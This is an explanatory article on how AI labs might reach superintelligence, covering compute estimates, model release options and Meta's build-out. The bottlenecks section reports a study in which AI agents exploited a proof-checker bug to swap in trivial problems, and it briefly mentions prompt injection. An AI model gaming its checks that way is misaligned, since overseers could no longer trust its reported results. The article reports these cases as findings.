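# How large AI labs might develop superintelligence, and whether the models would be open or closed

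## What superintelligence means and how large models are made

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms people, including large groups of experts, on virtually all intellectual tasks. It is still hypothetical in December 2026, though several of the largest AI companies say they intend to build it. Researchers disagree about how a company would get from today's models to a superintelligent one, and in particular about whether only the largest models could become superintelligent. The answer affects whether people outside the company could use it. A company that finishes such a model could keep it for its own staff, sell access to it, or let anyone download it. If the model was very expensive to train and might be dangerous if misused, the company has reasons to keep control of it.

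### Human-level AI and superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, defines two levels of AI. Human-level AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, exceeds what large groups of human experts can achieve across virtually all tasks and fields. Both definitions require breadth. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person, and AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting protein shapes, but neither qualifies because each does only one thing.

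By "large groups of experts", the DeepMind researchers mean tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years. A superintelligence would reliably beat that group and work at least ten times faster, finishing in a year or less. Over ten years, 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of skilled labour.

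The experts in this thought experiment have only the technology and knowledge of 2010. The limit matters because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on human performance would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, people could pass any test by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent once it does as well alone as it does with help from a large group of people. They set it aside, partly because it suggests that people would be obsolete, although someone would still have to put the system to uses that people find worthwhile.

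The gap between the two levels is wide. A system that only matched human experts in every field would be well above the median person and well below the ten-year group, though the DeepMind researchers accept that it could arguably be called a form of superintelligence too. The lower level isn't a clean threshold either. Current models already beat people at many things but lack generality, so the first AGI will already be superhuman at much of what it does. Both definitions are based on a theoretical scale, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The score can't be calculated exactly, and nobody will ever assemble the 20,000 experts. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that measuring general ability beyond the human range with a finite test is an unsolved problem, so any announcement that a lab has reached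 superintelligence will rest partly on judgement.

### Looser uses of the word

Companies also use the term for other things. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated July 30, 2025, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone a "personal superintelligence", an assistant that knows its user deeply, helps with that person's goals, and runs on devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He set no level of capability, and an assistant could do all of this while falling far short of DeepMind's threshold. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since used the word in a much stronger sense, warning about a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

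The US government uses "superintelligence" most loosely. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their documents and public communications. The order, published in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. That includes email spam filters, so a federal announcement about Super Intelligence may concern ordinary software. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition closer to the capabilities of advanced systems. Meanwhile, agencies mix the terms. Giella found both on the State Department's page about Pax Silica, an initiative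 on the AI supply chain.

### Pretraining, post-training and inference

Today's leading models are language models, which developers make and run in three stages: pretraining, post-training, and extra computation when the model is used. A model is essentially a very large mathematical function. Its parameters, or weights, are its adjustable numbers, and training means finding good values for them.

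Before training a model, engineers turn text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026), a US government research centre, describe a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a collection of more than two trillion tokens from many sources. The engineers tokenize the text, blend the sources so that every batch has the same mixture, and keep the result unchanged so that they can repeat the run exactly. If they change the vocabulary afterwards, they have to process all the text again.

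In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The loss measures the model's error, so a lower loss is better. For each prediction, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and developers average it over a large body of text. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69; at one in a hundred, it is 4.6. A model that gave each of 32,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.4.

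Marin, a nonprofit project that trains its models in public, is a well-documented example. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that its largest model finished pretraining on November 5, 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. The run processed 46.1 million tokens at each step, so the algorithm adjusted the weights about 390,000 times. Developers can forecast loss well. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that an earlier Marin model finished within 1% of the loss that the team had publicly predicted. Comparisons between models need more care, because some text is easier to predict. Dial warns against comparing the losses of two earlier Marin models because one had more computer code in its training data, and code lowers loss.

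Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has had no specific training as an assistant. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) defines post-training broadly, as everything the developers do to the model after that. One common method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks that a program or a person can score, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Most language models are now trained with reinforcement learning to work through a request in writing before they answer it, according to a report from The Register republished by SoylentNews (2026). Outsiders find this stage harder to copy than pretraining. Feuer notes that the freely available tools for reinforcement learning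 are immature compared with those of the leading labs, and that very little good data for it is public.

Inference means running a finished model. Developers now use it to get better results from the same weights, though they once treated it mainly as a cost of serving customers. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or it can produce many attempts and have a separate procedure select the best. Genewein and colleagues call this test-time scaling and note that it can extend a model's abilities beyond the limits of its training.

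### Size and training compute

Many recent models have two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for each token, and confusing them leads to large errors. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token through only a few of them. Marin's model has 384 experts in each such layer and uses eight for any given token, along with two shared experts that process every token. It has 535 billion parameters in total, of which 23 billion, or about 4%, are active at a time. Trinity-Large-Thinking, a model from the American start-up Arcee AI, uses an even smaller share. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* puts it at about 400 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active, with four of 256 experts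 in use per token. In Arcee's early runs, some experts stopped receiving tokens and the model stopped improving until the team changed how it balanced the load across experts and added several other fixes.

Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, since all the experts have to be at hand. Active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token takes. The unit of that arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s, which looks similar, is a speed.) A simple rule gives the approximate total for pretraining:

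training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six has two parts. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For Marin's model the sum is

6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Dial's figures for two earlier Marin runs agree with the rule. Training a model with 16 billion active parameters on one trillion tokens took about 10²³ FLOP, and training one with two billion active parameters on ten trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10²³. Developers can therefore use nearly the same compute to train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller one on more. Using Marin's total of 535 billion parameters in the formula, instead of its active parameters, would give an answer 23 times too high.

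The team planned to train for about 80 days on 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, with each chip averaging about 470 trillion useful operations per second. The rule leaves out, among other things, the extra arithmetic that long documents require, all of post-training, and the experiments and failed runs that come before a successful one. A lab therefore uses more compute in total than the figure for its final run.

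The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the compute needed for inference. Only the first two of the six operations apply, so Marin's model needs about 4.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for each input or output token. A chain of reasoning 100,000 tokens long uses a hundred times as much compute as a 1,000-token answer, but still only about two billionths of the compute used in pretraining. The model would have to process about 54 trillion tokens, three times as many as in pretraining, before inference had used as much compute as pretraining.

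### The range of release choices

When training is finished, the developer has files that contain the model's weights and has to decide who may use them and how. The most restrictive choice is internal use, where only the lab's own staff and software run the model and outsiders may not know it exists. A less restrictive choice is to give access to selected customers, independent testers or a government. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 sought a month of access for the US government to advanced models before their release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A third choice is to sell access to the public through an app or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model).

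In all three cases the model is closed, because the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. The developer can refuse a customer, watch for misuse, or switch the model off. Governments can also force a developer to switch a model off. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) recounts how a Commerce Department order forced the AI company Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, sees the episode as a reason to worry about closed models, because the people who relied on those two had no say in the decision.

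Once a developer releases a model's weights for download, it cannot recall the copies that others hold. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* explains that anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model and alter its weights by training it on additional data. The hardware requirement limits who can do this. Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, needs more than two terabytes of memory at full precision, or about eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can remove a model's safeguards through further training at little cost, and that licence terms are hard to enforce.

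Full publication covers the training data and code as well as the weights. Many companies call a model "open" when they have released only the weights, a practice Landay calls "open distribution". Outsiders can run and modify a model with the weights alone, but they need the data and code to reproduce it or to trace a behaviour back to the training data. The list in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) shows what full publication involves: the weights, saved copies from earlier points in training, the recipe for the data, and the code for preparing data, training and running the model.

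### From speculation to company goal

The idea of superintelligence is much older than the methods that companies now hope will produce it. The British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker alongside Alan Turing, described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He meant a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in intellectual activities, which is a lower bar than DeepMind's comparison with large groups of experts. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, a prediction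 that Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*. Nobody did, and for decades mostly philosophers, futurists and novelists discussed the subject. According to Genewein and colleagues, human-level AI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations over the past ten years. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta had the resources to build the infrastructure for it.

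## The four technical routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling, new methods, collectives of AI agents, and recursive self-improvement. Labs are already working on all four with today's models.

Scaling extends the approach that produced those models, using more training compute, more data, larger models and more inference compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly increases of 1.5-fold in computing per dollar, 2.5-fold in spending and threefold in algorithmic efficiency, then round the product, 11.25, down. Scaling is the only route with a record long enough to extrapolate, though forecasters can predict the growth in compute much better than the abilities that will result.

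New methods would change how a model learns or works, whatever its size. Some would extend the current design, for instance with a better memory. Others would replace it with a different architecture, a different training procedure, or chips that work more like neurons, and nobody can forecast breakthroughs of that kind.

A collective of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps, often with software tools) could be superintelligent even if no member was, much as a research institute can solve problems that none of its scientists could solve alone. A lab could organise such a collective deliberately, or one could emerge from a market in which agents buy and sell services.

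Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI improves AI research, which then produces better AI. The gains could come from better code and chip designs, better training data, or a division of labour that frees compute for further work. The loop might accelerate sharply or slow to a stop, and there is no precedent for predicting which.

### How the routes combine

A lab can combine these routes. With more compute, it can run more copies of a model to help with AI research. If the copies find a more efficient training method, the lab can use the compute it saves to train a larger model or run still more copies. Their output can also become training data. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero worked on this principle. It searched ahead for better moves than its neural network first suggested, trained the network on the results, and repeated the process until it was superhuman at chess,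 shogi and Go.

Labs could also shift effort to another route if one ran into trouble. If scaling stalled, they would have more reason to look for new methods. Genewein and colleagues think that if individual models stopped improving near human level while compute kept growing, labs could run millions of them within a few years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a wider set of five paths in *Superintelligence* (2014): AI, whole brain emulation (scanning a brain in detail and simulating it on a computer), biological enhancement of people, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. The labs now pursue superintelligence through AI alone, though the idea of better networks and organisations survives in a changed form, with AI agents as the members. Bostrom already thought that AI would plausibly reach superintelligence first, and he treated self-improvement as part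 of that path.

### What new methods would fix

According to Genewein and colleagues, researchers broadly agree that today's combination of pretraining, post-training and extra inference compute won't reach even human-level AI without further ingredients. Much current work concerns continual learning, long-term memory, world models and data efficiency.

Continual learning would let a model go on learning after its release. At present a model can use a document it is given, but its weights stay fixed while people use it. Training it again on new material can damage what it knew before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever pictured a superintelligence that starts out like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little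 and learns each job by doing it. Patel added that copies could learn every job in the economy at the same time and then pool what they had learned, which people can't do. The result might be superintelligent without improving its own software.

Long-term memory would help with projects that last for months. A model can take in only a limited stretch of text at once, called its context window. Long windows require a lot of computation because the standard design, the transformer, compares each token with all the others, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons. One remedy, retrieval, keeps documents outside the model and fetches the relevant ones. Another is an architecture such as Mamba or S4, which carries forward a running summary, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But the summary has a fixed size and may lose a detail that matters later.

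World models address weak planning. A world model internally represents how actions change a situation, so a system that has one can try out several plans before acting. Current models struggle to make good decisions in interactive settings. Genewein and colleagues suggest this is partly because records of other people's actions don't always contain enough information about cause and effect for a model to learn how to act from them.

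Sutskever considers data efficiency the most fundamental gap. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, with no one scoring each attempt. Evolution may explain part of this, since it gave people excellent vision. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, so Sutskever infers that the brain has a better general way of learning. He told Patel that he has ideas about what it is but can't discuss them. He also acknowledged that neurons may do more computation than scientists think, in which case a machine that learned as efficiently could be expensive to run.

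One partial remedy is a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take many thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A value function can provide feedback earlier, much as a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever expects value functions to save compute, but thinks a lab could get the same results without them, more slowly.

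### Safe Superintelligence and other new labs

Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its only planned product was a safe superintelligence, and its founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", as Fortune (2024) reported. Sutskever argues that a small lab can test a new idea without the world's largest computer, because no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips. He accepts that more compute helps build the best possible system, especially when every company uses the same methods.

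SSI has since sought much more compute. In July 2026, SSI and Nvidia announced an investment by Nvidia and access to its next generation of chips, which would raise SSI's compute tenfold (*Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership*, 2026). Sutskever said that the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up", but neither company has described it. Nvidia looked at the research before investing, which is some evidence that it is promising, but Nvidia also benefits when SSI buys its chips.

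In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, expected the company to launch its first model within days. The article also passed on speculation that the model could update its own weights while reading, a form of continual learning. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) found in October that SSI, with about $8 billion raised and some 50 employees, had still released no model, product or paper. It put the chance of any release or announcement in 2026 at 8%. The founders' plan to release nothing before superintelligence has softened, though. Sutskever told Patel that he had come to place more weight on deploying AI gradually, so that people can see what it does.

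SSI belongs to a wave of research start-ups known as neolabs. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded in two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published code. Their aims differ. Thinking Machines Lab, which made the open-weight model Inkling, offers a service for customising models. Conjecture has investigated systems with deliberately limited abilities and reasoning that people can follow. The funding shows that investors take new methods seriously, but SSI has given outsiders nothing to test.

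### Collectives of AI agents

Training a human specialist takes years, whereas a lab can copy an AI specialist, including its memory, as soon as a computer is free. The lab can start more copies when work arrives and pause them afterwards. Copies can also share experience far more directly than people can. One copy can replay another's records. If all the copies have the same weights, each can also calculate how its experience should change those weights, and the lab can then apply the average change to every copy.

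Division of labour adds to this. Agents can split up a problem that is too large for one context window, and a model trained for one kind of work may do it more cheaply than a general one. So far, developers tend to give the same model different instructions, so the specialisation is often superficial and the gains often come from agents working in parallel.

The drawback of using many agents is that they have to coordinate. If every agent exchanged messages with every other, ten agents would need 45 connections and a thousand would need 499,500. Human organisations limit this traffic with layers of management. Genewein and colleagues note that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so a collective might need fewer layers, but each message still uses compute.

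Researchers have begun to measure how the size and organisation of a team of agents affect its performance, though on teams far smaller than the ones in these scenarios. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, holding tools, prompts and compute constant. Teams did better than single agents when their organisation suited the task and worse when it didn't. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, 2026) studied identical agents that worked in sequence. The best number of agents depended on the type of task, and adding more lowered performance, mainly because of coordination overhead. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested systems of one to seven agents on command-line tasks. Cost rose roughly in line with complexity, while accuracy peaked at an intermediate size. Of the tasks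 that each configuration solved at least once, it solved fewer than half consistently across runs.

Extra agents often add little because they make the same mistakes. A standard formula from statistics shows the effect. If *N* agents each estimate a quantity and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging those of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.2, ten agents are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and a million are worth just under five. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), named after the finding that people pull less hard on a rope in larger teams, fits a law of its own to data from AI teams. One of its two parameters, β, shows whether growth still pays. When β is near zero the team has hit a hard ceiling, and when it is positive new agents still contribute independent evidence. Mixing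 different agents helps, according to *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), but it only delays the diminishing returns, and the variety has to be among correct lines of reasoning.

Most of this work concerns benchmark problems, and some of it covers only agents that vote or debate. A research programme that splits into thousands of separate experiments might gain more from adding agents. But Li and *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* both found that teams help only when the underlying model is good enough, so a lab can't use many weak agents instead of building a strong model.

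### Seven bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles that could slow or stop progress, and a possible counter to each. They link only some of the obstacles to particular routes. The other entries in the last column follow from how the routes work.

| Bottleneck | Main counter | Routes it would slow most |
|---|---|---|
| Too little high-quality data | Synthetic data, simulation, learning by interaction | Scaling |
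| Too little money, energy or hardware | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency | Scaling, collectives |
| Limits of neural networks | New methods, found partly with AI's help | Scaling, self-improvement |
| Research gets harder | Large numbers of AI researchers | New methods, self-improvement |
| Abstraction barrier | Learning from raw data and experiments; collectives | Scaling, self-improvement |
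| No good tests of superhuman ability | AI that helps to write tests and judge answers | Self-improvement, and training on every route |
| Deliberate slowdown | Commercial and military competition | All four |

By one estimate, developers will run out of high-quality human text to train on later this decade. Models can get worse when developers repeatedly train them on their own unselected output. Selecting or improving the output first, as AlphaZero did by searching ahead through possible moves, avoids the problem in some settings. This should work best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and less well where quality is a matter of judgement.

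Money, electricity and the speed of data transfer between chips all limit how much computing power labs can use. In very large systems, moving data can take longer than the arithmetic. These limits would matter less if progress came mainly from better methods.

The suspected limits of neural networks include invented facts, poor handling of uncertainty, and prompt injection, in which instructions in the text a model reads hijack it. Each problem is somewhat less severe in newer models, so gradual changes may be enough, but some could be inherent in training on a fixed collection of data.

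Research generally gets harder as a field matures. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that, with effective compute growing tenfold a year, a lab could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. They acknowledge that part of that growth comes from extra spending. Without it, their rates for hardware and algorithms combine to 4.5-fold growth a year, and the wait is about two years. That is still short compared with the decades over which chip research became harder. However, the calculation covers only thinking, and AI researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

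The evaluation problem has already appeared in an experiment. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, while some told their peers about the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. A self-improving system that trained on scores from a checker with this kind of bug would get better at cheating.

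*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) proposes checking AI against real outcomes, such as whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived. It adds an eighth obstacle, unreliable surroundings. If the website or service involved responds correctly at each step with probability δ, and the steps are independent, an agent completes *k* steps without a failure with probability δ^*k*. At 90% per step, a six-step task succeeds 53% of the time. A hundred-step task would need about 99.3% per step to succeed half the time. Agents that can retry will do better. Ding and Wang work for Alibaba, which runs the kind of commercial platform they recommend as a training ground.

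OpenAI has also deliberately slowed down, at least briefly. Its *People must remain in control of the future* disclosed that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. It also proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people, and allowing further progress only with adequate safeguards. On September 28 OpenAI held back a model because of its researchers' concerns, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). The next day it launched other products, and six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside audits. A company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors, as OpenAI complained, so such slowdowns are likely to stay short unless rivals or governments join in.

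### The abstraction barrier and the mathematics of 2026

The abstraction barrier is the least familiar of the seven, and AI's recent results in mathematics bear on it directly. Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind paper's co-authors, argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because an agent with experience of the physical world must connect reality to symbols. Today's models learn ideas such as force and causality from people who had already worked them out. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's, but with only pre-Newtonian scientific knowledge. Their intuition, offered without experimental evidence, is that the model would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

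In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that he had worked on it with the company's model Claude. Genewein and colleagues list other AI results from the year, including a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can become infinite in finite time when an outside force is added, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups.

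These proofs rule out a simple version of the barrier, in which a model that learned from human writing could only repeat what people already knew. They are weaker evidence against Lerchner's version, because people had posed the problems and defined their terms. Genewein and colleagues class AI's achievements so far as mostly exploration within concepts that people supplied. Stronger evidence would be a concept that first appeared in an AI's proof and that mathematicians then found useful elsewhere. Mathematics is also a favourable case because checking a proof doesn't require a physical experiment. New ideas in physics or biology have to pass experiments that can't run faster than the chemical reaction or organism allows.

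Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested a harder test in 2025: whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. He said AI could not do this at the time. A system that failed this test might still meet DeepMind's definition of superintelligence if enough fast copies of it, using existing concepts, could outperform tens of thousands of experts.

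## What a lab's superintelligence programme consists of

Whichever route a lab favours, it needs computers, data and people, and it has to decide repeatedly whether to train a more capable model. All of this work makes up a superintelligence programme, which has about ten overlapping stages. For example, a lab has to arrange electricity years before it trains anything at a new site, and it can start testing a model for dangerous abilities before training ends.

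| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and chips | Money, land, electricity | Compute | Power connections, chip supply |
| Data and training environments | Text, records of work, experts' time | Training text and scored tasks | Tasks that nobody can score reliably |
| Research staff | Pay, access to compute | Ideas, experiment designs | Few people have trained frontier models |
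| Small experiments | Ideas, compute | A recipe and a forecast for the main run | Effects that appear only in large models |
| Main pretraining run | Recipe, data, a very large cluster | Base model | Hardware failures, data transfer between chips |
| Post-training | Base model, scored tasks | A model that can do useful work | Quality of the tasks and scoring |
| Internal deployment | New model, the lab's own projects | Faster research, early signs of faults | How far staff can trust the model |
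| Safety testing | New model, testers | Risk assessment | Time, and models that recognise tests |
| Securing the weights | Model files, security staff | Restricted access | Inconvenience to researchers, outside software |
| Decision on the next model | Forecasts, test results, budget | Approval, delay or refusal | Competition, weak evidence about risk |

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta built its current programme almost from scratch in 2025 and 2026. Japan Today's *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026) links the overhaul to Llama 4, a 2025 release that lagged behind models from American, Chinese and French competitors. In mid-2025 Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang in charge. Wang had co-founded Scale AI, which sells labelled data for training models. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the company, according to daily.dev. Zuckerberg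 also hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often approaching people himself. Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI research for 12 years, left.

Wang's group trains the models and does the longer-term research. A second unit works alongside it, supplying what an internal memo reported by Fortune (2026) called "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". Many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging, so that product work would continue whatever happened to the research.

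The labs spent nine months rebuilding Meta's software and training methods before releasing Muse Spark in April 2026. They deliberately made this first model small. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) explains that each generation is meant to validate the methods before the company trains a bigger model. According to Fortune (2026), a July update emphasised capable agents at very low cost.

In October Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models*. Meta had come close to the frontier in little more than a year, but catching up is easier than leading because new recruits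 know what has already worked elsewhere.

### Data centres, chips and power

Meta trained the Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, a group of data centres in New Albany, Ohio. According to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, Meta has finished the first stage, and the complete site should contain around a million GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, and draw about one gigawatt. One gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes.

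The figures of one gigawatt and a million GPUs for Prometheus are hard to reconcile. Lockwood (2026), in *Meta's GB200 cluster*, describes a cluster Meta has disclosed that has 83,000 GPUs in five buildings and draws 150 megawatts. At that rate, about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, a gigawatt would run only about 550,000 GPUs. A million would need either much more power or chips that use less.

The smaller cluster gives an idea of how much compute a large training run might use. Marin's team planned for 470 trillion useful operations per second from each chip of the same type. At that speed, 90 days on 83,000 chips would provide

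83,000 × (4.7 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

or about 120 times the pretraining compute of Marin's model. This is an illustration and not an estimate for Muse Wonder.

Meta's next site, Hyperion, in rural Louisiana, is much larger. In July 2026 Meta raised its infrastructure budget for the five-gigawatt site from $10 billion to $50 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*). OpenAI's Stargate project has a figure of $500 billion for ten gigawatts, which is five times as much per gigawatt (Infobae, 2026, *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar*). Chips probably explain much of the difference, if Stargate's figure includes them and Meta's covers mainly buildings and power equipment.

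Meta planned capital spending of $115–135 billion across all its sites for 2026, according to daily.dev. The Forbes India article *Sam Altman* puts large technology companies' spending on AI data centres and chips that year at an estimated $500 billion.

Electricity is cheap compared with the equipment that uses it. At an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt for a year costs about $530 million, roughly 1% of Stargate's construction cost per gigawatt. Getting enough electricity to one place in time is harder. Meta and the utility Entergy plan ten gas-fired power stations totalling 7.4 gigawatts for Hyperion, according to ServerNews' *Meta построит ещё семь газовых электростанций для своего гигантского ИИ ЦОД Hyperion*. Entergy supplies 12 gigawatts to Louisiana today. Meta has also agreed to pay for 386 kilometres of transmission lines.

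Meta signed three nuclear deals for Prometheus, which could support up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035. TerraPower, one of the suppliers, will deliver its first new reactors in 2032 at the earliest. Vistra, another supplier, will sell Meta more than two gigawatts from plants that already feed the regional grid. Jesse Jenkins, an energy researcher at Princeton, warned in WTOP News' *Meta lines up massive supply of nuclear power* (2026) that connecting Prometheus without a new source of power would raise electricity prices across the region.

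### How labs divide their compute

A lab has to divide its compute among experiments, the main training run and its users. In the best-known public estimate, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $2 billion of it on serving users and $5 billion on research and development. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and unreleased models, and only a minority to the final training runs of released models.

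The split may be different now, because ChatGPT has passed 800 million weekly users, according to Forbes India, and newer models use far more compute to reason through each request. Still, the estimate shows why the cost of one training run is a poor guide to the cost of a programme. A company that could afford the final run but not the experiments would have to use training methods developed by others.

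### Data and training environments

Besides text for pretraining, a lab needs scored tasks for reinforcement learning. The environment for a task might contain a copy of an accounting program, a set of invoices to process, and code that checks the resulting accounts. Specialist companies now build such environments and hire experts to write and mark the tasks. SemiAnalysis reports that three of them, Mercor, Surge and Handshake, each have annual revenue of more than $1 billion, and that several firms barely a year old are near $100 million.

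SemiAnalysis uses this market to challenge Sutskever's 2024 remark that data is the fossil fuel of AI. The comparison implies a fixed supply, whereas labs can pay people to produce more data. That is a fair reply for work that experts already know how to do, but paying experts more won't enable them to score work beyond their own ability.

Microsoft is looking for training data inside its customers' businesses. It offers them private environments in which a model learns from records of real work, including the steps taken and decisions made. Those records stay with the customer, so they help Microsoft adapt a model to that organisation more than they help it build a better general model.

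### Researchers and small experiments

Meta offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million, according to reports cited by Brodsky in *Meta’s superintelligence lab turns speculation into engineering*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called such offers a bet that a "medium-sized handful of people" would make the breakthroughs (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). The sums seem less strange when compared with the cost of hardware. A hundred packages of $100 million would total $10 billion, less than a tenth of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. A researcher who made $100 billion of hardware 1% more productive would be worth about $1 billion.

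Most other employees don't benefit from this reasoning. In May 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, partly to offset its infrastructure spending, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*.

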